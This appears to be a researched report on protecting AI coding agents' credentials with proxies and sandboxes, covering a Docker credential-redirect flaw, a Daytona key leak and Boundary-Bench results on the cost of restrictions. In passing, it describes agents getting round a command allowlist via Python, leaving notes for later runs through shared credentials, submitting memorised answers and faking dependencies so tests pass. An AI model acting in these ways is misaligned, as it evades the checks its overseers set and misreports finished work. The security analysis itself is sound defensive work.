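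Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that later runs did not fully apply these answers. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Docker checked whether the developer had approved the service but not whether the destination was still one of the approved hosts.

For example, a developer might approve a kit that sends an Anthropic key to api.anthropic.com. If an attacker then took over the kit and published an update that specified a different server, the proxy would send the real key there on the next run without requiring new approval. Because a kit can also specify which hosts its sandbox may contact, the same update could permit the connection to that server.

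| | CVE-2026-136998 |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | From 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0 |
| Fix released | Version 0.55.0, on 30 November 2026 |
| Affected services | Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI |
| What the log showed | An allowed connection, but not that the proxy had added a key |
| Known misuse | No widespread exploitation confirmed |

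All 13 services were vulnerable because they used the same code. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic key. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* says a kit the developer had approved only once could send a real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker.

In this attack, the key stayed outside the sandbox, so the agent couldn't send it out itself. But the proxy held the key, and a file written by someone else determined where the proxy sent it. A credential proxy is therefore only as safe as its rule for choosing destinations, and an attacker who can change that rule can steal the key without breaking into the sandbox.

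Docker had intended to prevent this. Its August documentation said Docker would ask for approval again if a kit requested hosts that the saved answer didn't cover. Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved hosts, separately for API keys and for tokens from an OAuth login. It also treats a saved approval that lists no hosts as missing. According to the documentation, between August and December Docker also began requiring a saved approval for third-party kits in an older format, which used to receive keys without one.

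The gap in the log makes past theft hard to detect. A developer would have to spot an unfamiliar hostname among the allowed connections, or notice unexpected charges from the provider. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their saved approvals and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. Anyone who ran an updated third-party kit on an affected version has reason to replace the keys even without seeing suspicious activity, because the log might not show a theft.

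### A key left in memory at Daytona

Daytona, a company that provides sandboxes, had a different problem in April 2026. A key that should have stayed outside the sandbox was inside it. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), logging in to a sandbox with the company's command-line tool or programming library passed the user's API key to a process inside the sandbox. In the default configuration, anyone who could run commands there could gain administrator rights without a password and read the key from memory.

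The key had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox. Anyone who stole it could typically have reached the organisation's other sandboxes and read or changed their files.

A researcher reported the flaw on 9 April at 16:00 UTC. Daytona reproduced it by 18:15 and had fixed it in every region by 20:44. Its proxy now removes the key from each incoming request before the request reaches the sandbox. Docker's proxy instead adds a key to outgoing requests, but both proxies keep the key outside the sandbox.

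Daytona found no sign of misuse but says it can't rule misuse out, because a thief's requests would have looked like the user's own in its logs. It told affected users to replace their keys and not to treat this as just a precaution. A search of environment variables, like Khan's, would not have found a key in another process's memory.

### Sixteen checks on a credential vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026, and looked in more places, though not in memory. The vault gives the agent's code only a list of connectors, which are named entries for services such as GitHub. Each connector has a configured address, and a component outside the sandbox adds the credential to requests to that address.

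Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments with 16 checks and decided in advance what should happen in each. One experiment used a GitHub connector and the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service. The main checks were as follows.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Search the environment variables | No credential in any of the 20 |
| Look for 12 common credential files | None existed |
| Inspect the headers of a GitHub request before sending it | No credential visible |
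| Send a request to GitHub | GitHub recognised the user |
| Contact three sites that repeat the request they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Call OpenAI without a connector for it | OpenAI rejected the call because it had no key |
| Ask two cloud addresses that can supply temporary credentials | No answer within six seconds |

All 16 checks turned out as expected, which suggests that the vault added the credential for GitHub and withheld it elsewhere. The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no internet connection would also have kept the credential from the other sites.

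The FRED connector was secure but didn't work. The vault was configured to send the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED rejected the call. The 16 successful checks don't reflect this failure because the researchers scored security separately from whether a connector worked.

The checks were fixed and did not include an attacker trying to get around the vault. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, DNS rebinding or a configured destination that an attacker had taken over. None of the checks changed a connector's address after someone had approved it, so they could have missed a flaw like Docker's.

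The researchers also estimated how much a vault reduces eight threats, using their own judgement to score each by likelihood times impact on a scale up to 25. The score for theft of a credential from the agent's environment falls from 20 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because a token that allows file deletion still allows it when a vault supplies the token.

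For secrets that users paste into prompts, the score falls from 25 to 4. This seems to assume that users will stop pasting secrets, but a vault only removes the need to do so. The score for prompt injection falls less, from 25 to 12, because planted instructions can still direct the agent to misuse a connector. The paper calls prompt injection one of the two threats that change least, but its score falls by more than half, while the score for a misconfigured connector falls only from 9 to 6.

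### Two other designs: Terok and SplitBench

Terok and SplitBench both combine a credential proxy with further limits. Terok is an open-source environment for everyday programming, built at a German research centre. SplitBench is for testing agents that may try to cheat.

Terok runs each task in its own container. It keeps keys in a vault outside it, encrypted with the computer's security chip if there is one, and inserts them into outgoing requests. A firewall blocks unknown destinations until the user allows them. Vyskočil and colleagues regard the firewall as a second layer of protection for the model provider's key, because it should stop the agent from sending the key to an unauthorised server even if the key got into the container.

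Terok handles Git more cautiously than Claude Code on the web. The agent pushes to a separate repository on the developer's computer, and nothing reaches GitHub until the developer forwards it. A developer could catch a password in a commit before it leaves the machine. But the researchers admit reviewing the changes is not easy, especially if the agent has hidden something. Terok also can't yet pass pull requests and issues in both directions, so the agent can't do all of its GitHub work through Terok. The paper reports no attack tests.

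*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes SplitBench, in which the agent reaches its model through a relay, a proxy that adds the provider's key. By default the relay forwards only requests for the model to generate output. It blocks the provider's file storage, where an agent in one test run could leave notes for another. It also blocks tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search, because their traffic would bypass SplitBench's network filter.

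This rule would have stopped the upload from Claude Cowork, since storing a file is not a request for model output. It is simpler than Anthropic's session check, but an agent that needs the provider's file storage or web search can't work under this rule.

SplitBench also uses firewall rules to stop the relay from reaching the machine it runs on or private network addresses, even if an attacker has taken control of the relay. The researchers attacked SplitBench with agents that could read all of its grading code, and no agent passed a task through a flaw in the framework. Those attacks aimed to get a better score, so they provide little evidence of how well the relay protects the key.

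The five designs differ mainly in what they check before adding a key or letting a request through.

| Design | What the agent receives | Main check outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web, for Git | A limited credential for the proxy | Repository and branch |
| Docker Sandboxes | A placeholder | Whether the host is approved for that key |
| Corvic's vault | The connector's name | Whether the address is the connector's own |
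| Terok, for Git | Access to a local copy of the repository | A person's review |
| SplitBench, for the model provider | Access to the relay | Whether the request is for model output |

### What the agent can still do

When a proxy keeps a key outside the sandbox, the agent can still use the access that the key gives. If the agent follows planted instructions, it can misuse that access. Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them for someone who shouldn't have them.

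Docker suggests taking the GitHub token from the developer's existing command-line login. This token normally gives access to all the developer's repositories, and Docker's proxy adds it to requests for six GitHub hosts, including the one for gists. An agent could therefore publish source code in a gist or create a public repository for screenshots. Anthropic's Git proxy is more restrictive because it approves particular pushes, while Docker's approves whole hosts.

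Agents have misused shared credentials even when no attacker was involved. Houlamy and colleagues describe agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations that were allowed to reach a package mirror and used its shared credentials to build a message board, where they left notes for later runs.

Kenney and colleagues recommend checking each request's method and path outside the model, and asking a person before the agent deletes or publishes anything. This would catch more misuse, but it would bring back the approval requests that people stop reading. Jha and colleagues' survey lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open problem.

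Credential proxies also don't protect the data that the agent needs for its work. Source code has to be in the sandbox, and so does any customer data the agent uses for testing. The agent can also read the project's history, including any password that someone once committed to the repository. It can read any .env file in the project folder too. Khan mentions having more than 20 repositories on one laptop, some with .env files that contain real keys. Running an agent on one of those projects could bring the keys into the sandbox along with the code.

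This kind of proxy doesn't work for some secrets. Docker adds keys to the headers of web requests, but most databases use their own protocols, so the agent usually needs the actual password to run tests against a database. Apiiro found many database passwords, and a proxy for web requests would not have kept them out of the sandbox.

Central storage also has a drawback, because a vault that holds everyone's keys is a valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored on its platform and advised them to replace their keys.

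### Short-lived and narrow keys

Limiting a key's lifetime or permissions reduces the damage if it leaks. An experiment at Stony Brook University suggests a short lifetime helps more with some keys than with others. According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis published 300 software packages, called images, on public registries. Each image contained decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic.

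Bots used the Amazon keys in the first 100 images a median of 51 seconds after publication, and had used all of them within 15 minutes. If the keys had expired an hour after publication, a typical thief would still have had about 59 minutes to use one. An hour is probably enough to copy data or create another way in, so a cloud key's permissions matter more than its lifetime.

The AI keys followed a different pattern. Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication and then mostly left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last upload, someone used one key to send 143 requests in less than a day, emptying the account. Those requests would have failed if the key had expired after one day. The researchers suspect that thieves hold such keys until they find a buyer.

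In the second round, some of the AI keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model. But an agent needs a key that can run a model, so this restriction can't protect the agent's key. A low spending limit would at least cap the loss.

These bots were searching public places for any working key. An attacker who has planted instructions for a particular agent could be ready to use a stolen AI key at once, so a short key lifetime would help less.

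A proxy makes it easier to replace keys often. Docker can fetch a key from a password manager or Amazon's secret store when the agent needs it, and by default keeps it for 55 minutes before fetching it again. The developer can replace the key in one place without changing anything in the sandbox. Only the service that issued the key can make it expire.

Expiry doesn't stop an agent from misusing a key through the proxy, because the proxy can replace an expired key with a new one. Narrow permissions still limit what the agent can do. If the proxy's GitHub token can only read a single repository, GitHub will refuse to create a gist with it, no matter what instructions the agent is following.

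## Boundary-Bench: what restrictions cost in success and money

Narrow permissions and short allowlists limit what an agent can leak, but they can also keep it from finishing its work. Accomplish AI released Boundary-Bench in August 2026 to measure this effect. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 pairings of a model and an agent program on the same 89 tasks at three levels of restriction. They recorded how many tasks each pairing completed and how much its model calls cost.

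The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and are command-line jobs, such as compiling old software, configuring a web server or recovering lost changes in Git. According to *Terminal-Bench*, the paper on version 2.0, each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and tests that check the result. Each pairing attempted each task three times at each level, for 9,612 runs in all. Claude models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's models in Codex, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four other models in Terminus-2.

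| Level | Network | Files | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No limits | No limits | Administrator (root) |
| Ordinary user | No limits | No added limits | No administrator rights |
| Strict | 205 permitted domains | Read-only outside the project, temporary folders and the agent program's own folders | No administrator rights, and no program can gain them |

The operating system enforces these limits on the agent and on every program it starts. Nobody tells the agent about them, so it finds out only when a command fails. Even at the strict level, the agent can read anything an ordinary user can. As in the local sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code, the network limit would keep a key from leaving.

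The researchers adapted the 205-domain list from the default list for Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic publishes in full in *Configure cloud environments*. They added the service that ran the models but no task-specific domains. The list covers GitHub, the main package registries and wildcard entries for Amazon's and Google's clouds. It leaves out Hugging Face, Debian's software mirrors and CRAN, the main package archive for the statistics language R.

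### Every pairing lost success and cost more

The costs in this table are for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Model | Success, open | Success, ordinary user | Success, strict | Cost, open to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 to $58.88 (+29.2%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 to $123.49 (+167.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $24.60 to $30.27 (+23.0%) |
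| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316.44 to $375.30 (+18.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215.26 to $290.11 (+34.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123.44 to $164.23 (+33.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 to $138.21 (+21.4%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30.12 to $39.40 (+30.8%) |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $24.93 to $36.62 (+46.9%) |
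| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 to $15.41 (+16.0%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19.34 to $26.26 (+35.8%) |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $19.82 to $26.63 (+34.4%) |

Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most at the strict level, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well as Grok 4.5 at the strict level at less than half the cost.

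The researchers give no confidence intervals for these changes, but they report the standard deviation across the three attempts, which ranges from 0.5 to 4.8 points. The drop from open to strict is larger than that for every pairing, but a difference of two or three points between pairings could be chance. Claude Fable 5's results come from a mixture of models, because Anthropic's safety classifiers passed 29.9% of its requests to Opus 4.8.

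Grok 4.5's small loss depends on the program it ran in, so a team can't predict a restriction's effect from the model alone. In Codex, restrictions lowered the same model's success from 76.8% to 62.9%, a loss of 13.9 points, and raised its cost by 98%.

### Seven impossible tasks and five faulty graders

Before attributing failures to the agents, Davidovich and colleagues checked which tasks were still possible at the strict level. They replayed each task's reference solution under the restrictions, and 50 still worked. For another 32, they wrote a new solution that complied. The remaining seven have no permitted solution.

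Six of the seven require the agent to write to a protected system folder, for example to install a program for all users. The seventh, which asks for the number of tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face, is the only task that the allowlist alone makes impossible. In 13 runs, agents passed it anyway by submitting the exact number the grader expected. The grader didn't check whether the agent had the dataset, and the models may have memorised the answer.

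Without these seven tasks, Sonnet 5's loss shrinks from 18.3 points to 13.5 and Grok 4.5's from 7.1 to 2.4. The seven tasks also account for 60% of Grok 4.5's cost increase. They cost about $1.30 at the open level and about $48 at the strict level. Grok 4.5's cost on the other 82 tasks rose by 68%.

The graders for five other tasks rejected valid work because they checked for a tool only in its usual system location. One of these tasks was to build the database program SQLite. Agents without administrator rights built it in the project folder, as instructed, and the original grader failed all 36 strict-level runs. A corrected grader that also checked the project folder passed 80.6% of them.

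The correction raised a second task from 0% to 19.4% and left the other three unchanged. In one of those three, agents installed an R package and nearly always computed the right statistics, but a new R session couldn't find the package. The table uses the original graders, so it overstates the average loss at the strict level by about one point.

### How runs failed

This table covers the 82 possible tasks and uses the corrected graders.

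| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Agents rarely gave up. About 59% of the extra failures at the strict level were timeouts, and about 37% were wrong solutions. Models in Terminus-2 produced most of the extra timeouts, while the extra failures in Codex were mostly wrong solutions. Successful runs at the strict level took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens than successful runs by the same pairing on the same task at the open level.

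To see what the money was spent on, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per level on each of two tasks, building a C compiler and training an image classifier with an old software library. The median cost roughly tripled on both. The success rate stayed at about 84% on the compiler task but fell from 90% to 29% on the classifier task. In nearly all the strict runs, the agent abandoned the blocked route and built the tools from source or found substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

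At the strict level, 2,051 runs had complete enough records to count blocked actions. Agents had at least one action blocked in 675 of these runs, about a third. The network limit blocked something in 500 runs, the privilege limit in 283 and the file limit in 158.

Runs with at least one network block had 10.5 on average, and about 62% of all network blocks came from retrying a destination that the proxy had already refused in that run. Package installers retry automatically, so the agent didn't necessarily choose to try again.

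### Administrator rights and the network

Most of the drop in success occurs when the agent loses administrator rights. Across all 12 pairings, average success fell from 73.7% with those rights to 61.4% at the ordinary-user level, where the network was still open. The strict level's allowlist, read-only files and tighter privileges together lowered it by only another 2.0 points, to 59.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 71.9% to 56.6% and then to 53.9%, while Grok 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 73.0% and then rose to 74.9%.

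Four pairings did slightly better at the strict level than at the ordinary-user level, probably by chance, since the strict level includes every limit of the ordinary-user level. The impossible tasks also explain about half of the first drop, because an agent that can't write to system folders already fails six of them.

These figures suggest that the network and file limits reduce success only slightly further, but they don't isolate the network's effect. The strict level also changes files and privileges, so the 2.0 points can't be attributed to the domain list. The order in which restrictions are added also affects the results. If a task requires a package from a Debian mirror and the usual installer needs administrator rights, the installation already fails at the ordinary-user level, so blocking the mirror adds no new failure. If the researchers had added the allowlist first, more of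 the loss might have appeared as an effect of the network limits.

Of the 39 reference solutions that fail at the strict level, 7 fail because of the network limit alone, and file or privilege limits play a part in the other 32 failures. This division is rough because it reflects what one known solution to each task needed, and agents often found another way.

The extra limits affected Grok 4.5's cost more clearly than its success. Its cost rose from $46.20 to $81.59 when it lost administrator rights, and then to $123.49 at the strict level. The other pairings' costs rose much less, and two of them cost less at the strict level than at the ordinary-user level.

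### Restricting only the network

Davidovich and colleagues measured how restrictions affected task success and spending, but not whether they prevented leaks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* by turning restrictions on and off one at a time. They ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and repeated each task ten times per setting.

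Two Boundary-Bench tasks tested network limits. The agent had to repair a project's dependencies in one and a summary of its automated tests in the other. The researchers planted an installation script or a reporting address that would send out a marker. With the network restricted, the share of attack checks that found a successful attack fell from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the share of passed checks on the legitimate work also fell, from 90.9% to 66.4%.

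Of the 162 checks lost, 161 were for steps that needed the network. The number of passing checks on the code itself went from 437 to 436 out of 480, so the restriction didn't make the model noticeably worse at programming. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the network limit blocked the package registry, so the package never arrived and its malicious script never ran.

Both tasks required the network, so the 24.5-point loss is a poor estimate of the loss on ordinary work. The restriction also increased token use by 42% across the six programs, although two of them used fewer tokens.

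Zhu and colleagues tested other restrictions on different tasks, so the rows below show each trade-off but don't rank the restrictions.

| Restriction | Successful attack checks, off to on | Passed task checks, off to on |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | 57.1% to 0.8% | 90.9% to 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% to 0.8% | 69.8% to 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% to 50.0% | 99.2% to 97.7% |
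| Limits on file locations | 95.0% to 46.9% | 81.6% to 81.9% |
| A second model reviews approval requests | 95.6% to 29.2% | 95.4% to 77.1% |

A list of permitted commands interfered little with the work but left half of the attacks possible. In one run, the agent program rejected a malicious checking tool, and the agent then started the same tool through Python, which was on the list. Approval review lowered task success by 18.3 points, which is another argument for a sandbox that makes most approval prompts unnecessary, as Claude Code's does.

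### Projects prepared in advance

An agent can do a lot offline if its tools and packages are already installed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 642 programming tasks from real projects. Each agent started with a prepared copy of the project, and while it worked its sandbox could reach only the server that ran the model. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%.

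Opus 5 failed only four tasks, so the lack of network access can have caused at most four failures. Restrictions interfere more with Terminal-Bench tasks, because installing software and configuring a machine are often the task itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is probably the better guide for a team whose agents mostly fix bugs, but its maintainers had removed or repaired faulty tasks, and a company's own projects may be less tidy.

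An open network can also make an agent look more capable than it is. On an earlier version of the benchmark, a frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those once GitHub was blocked. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the other 114 would look like losses caused by the restriction. Such copying probably explains little of the loss in Boundary-Bench, where GitHub stayed on the permitted list.

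Blocking downloads led a few agents to make a fake version of a dependency they couldn't fetch. Their work passed the tests in their own sandbox but failed when Dan and colleagues applied only the agents' code changes to a clean copy of the project. A team that restricts downloads therefore has a good reason to run its final tests in a fresh environment.

### Choosing a domain list

A team can estimate much of the effect of a proposed list before any agent runs by installing, building and testing its projects under it. In Boundary-Bench, a similar check separated the tasks that restrictions affected little from those they affected much more. On the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked, success went from 73.8% at the open level to 71.8% at the strict level, and the average cost per task was 1.14 times as high. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to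 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.59 times as high.

When the check fails, the team can add the missing source or install the package during setup. Codex's cloud service and Claude Code on the web both allow this. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic reuses the prepared environment for about seven days.

Telling the agent which sources it can use might save money, since the agents in Boundary-Bench had to discover the limits by failing, but the researchers didn't test this. A spending limit for each task would at least cap the cost of attempts at something impossible, like the $48 Grok 4.5 spent on seven tasks.

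The strict level caused only a small extra loss, but its list still allowed 205 domains, so there was often another way to get a blocked file. When one task's language model was unavailable because Hugging Face was blocked, the researchers' own solution downloaded an identical copy from Amazon's cloud storage. Secrets could also leak through the wildcard entry that allowed this download. Removing the entry would close that route, but some tasks would then fail unless the team supplied the files in advance. Boundary-Bench has no results for a narrower list, so it doesn't show that the extra loss would stay small with a short one.

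A team mainly worried about leaks could also consider letting the agent keep its administrator rights, since losing them caused most of the drop in success. This is reasonable only if the network filter runs outside the machine the agent controls, as it does in Docker Sandboxes, because otherwise the agent could use those rights to switch the filter off.
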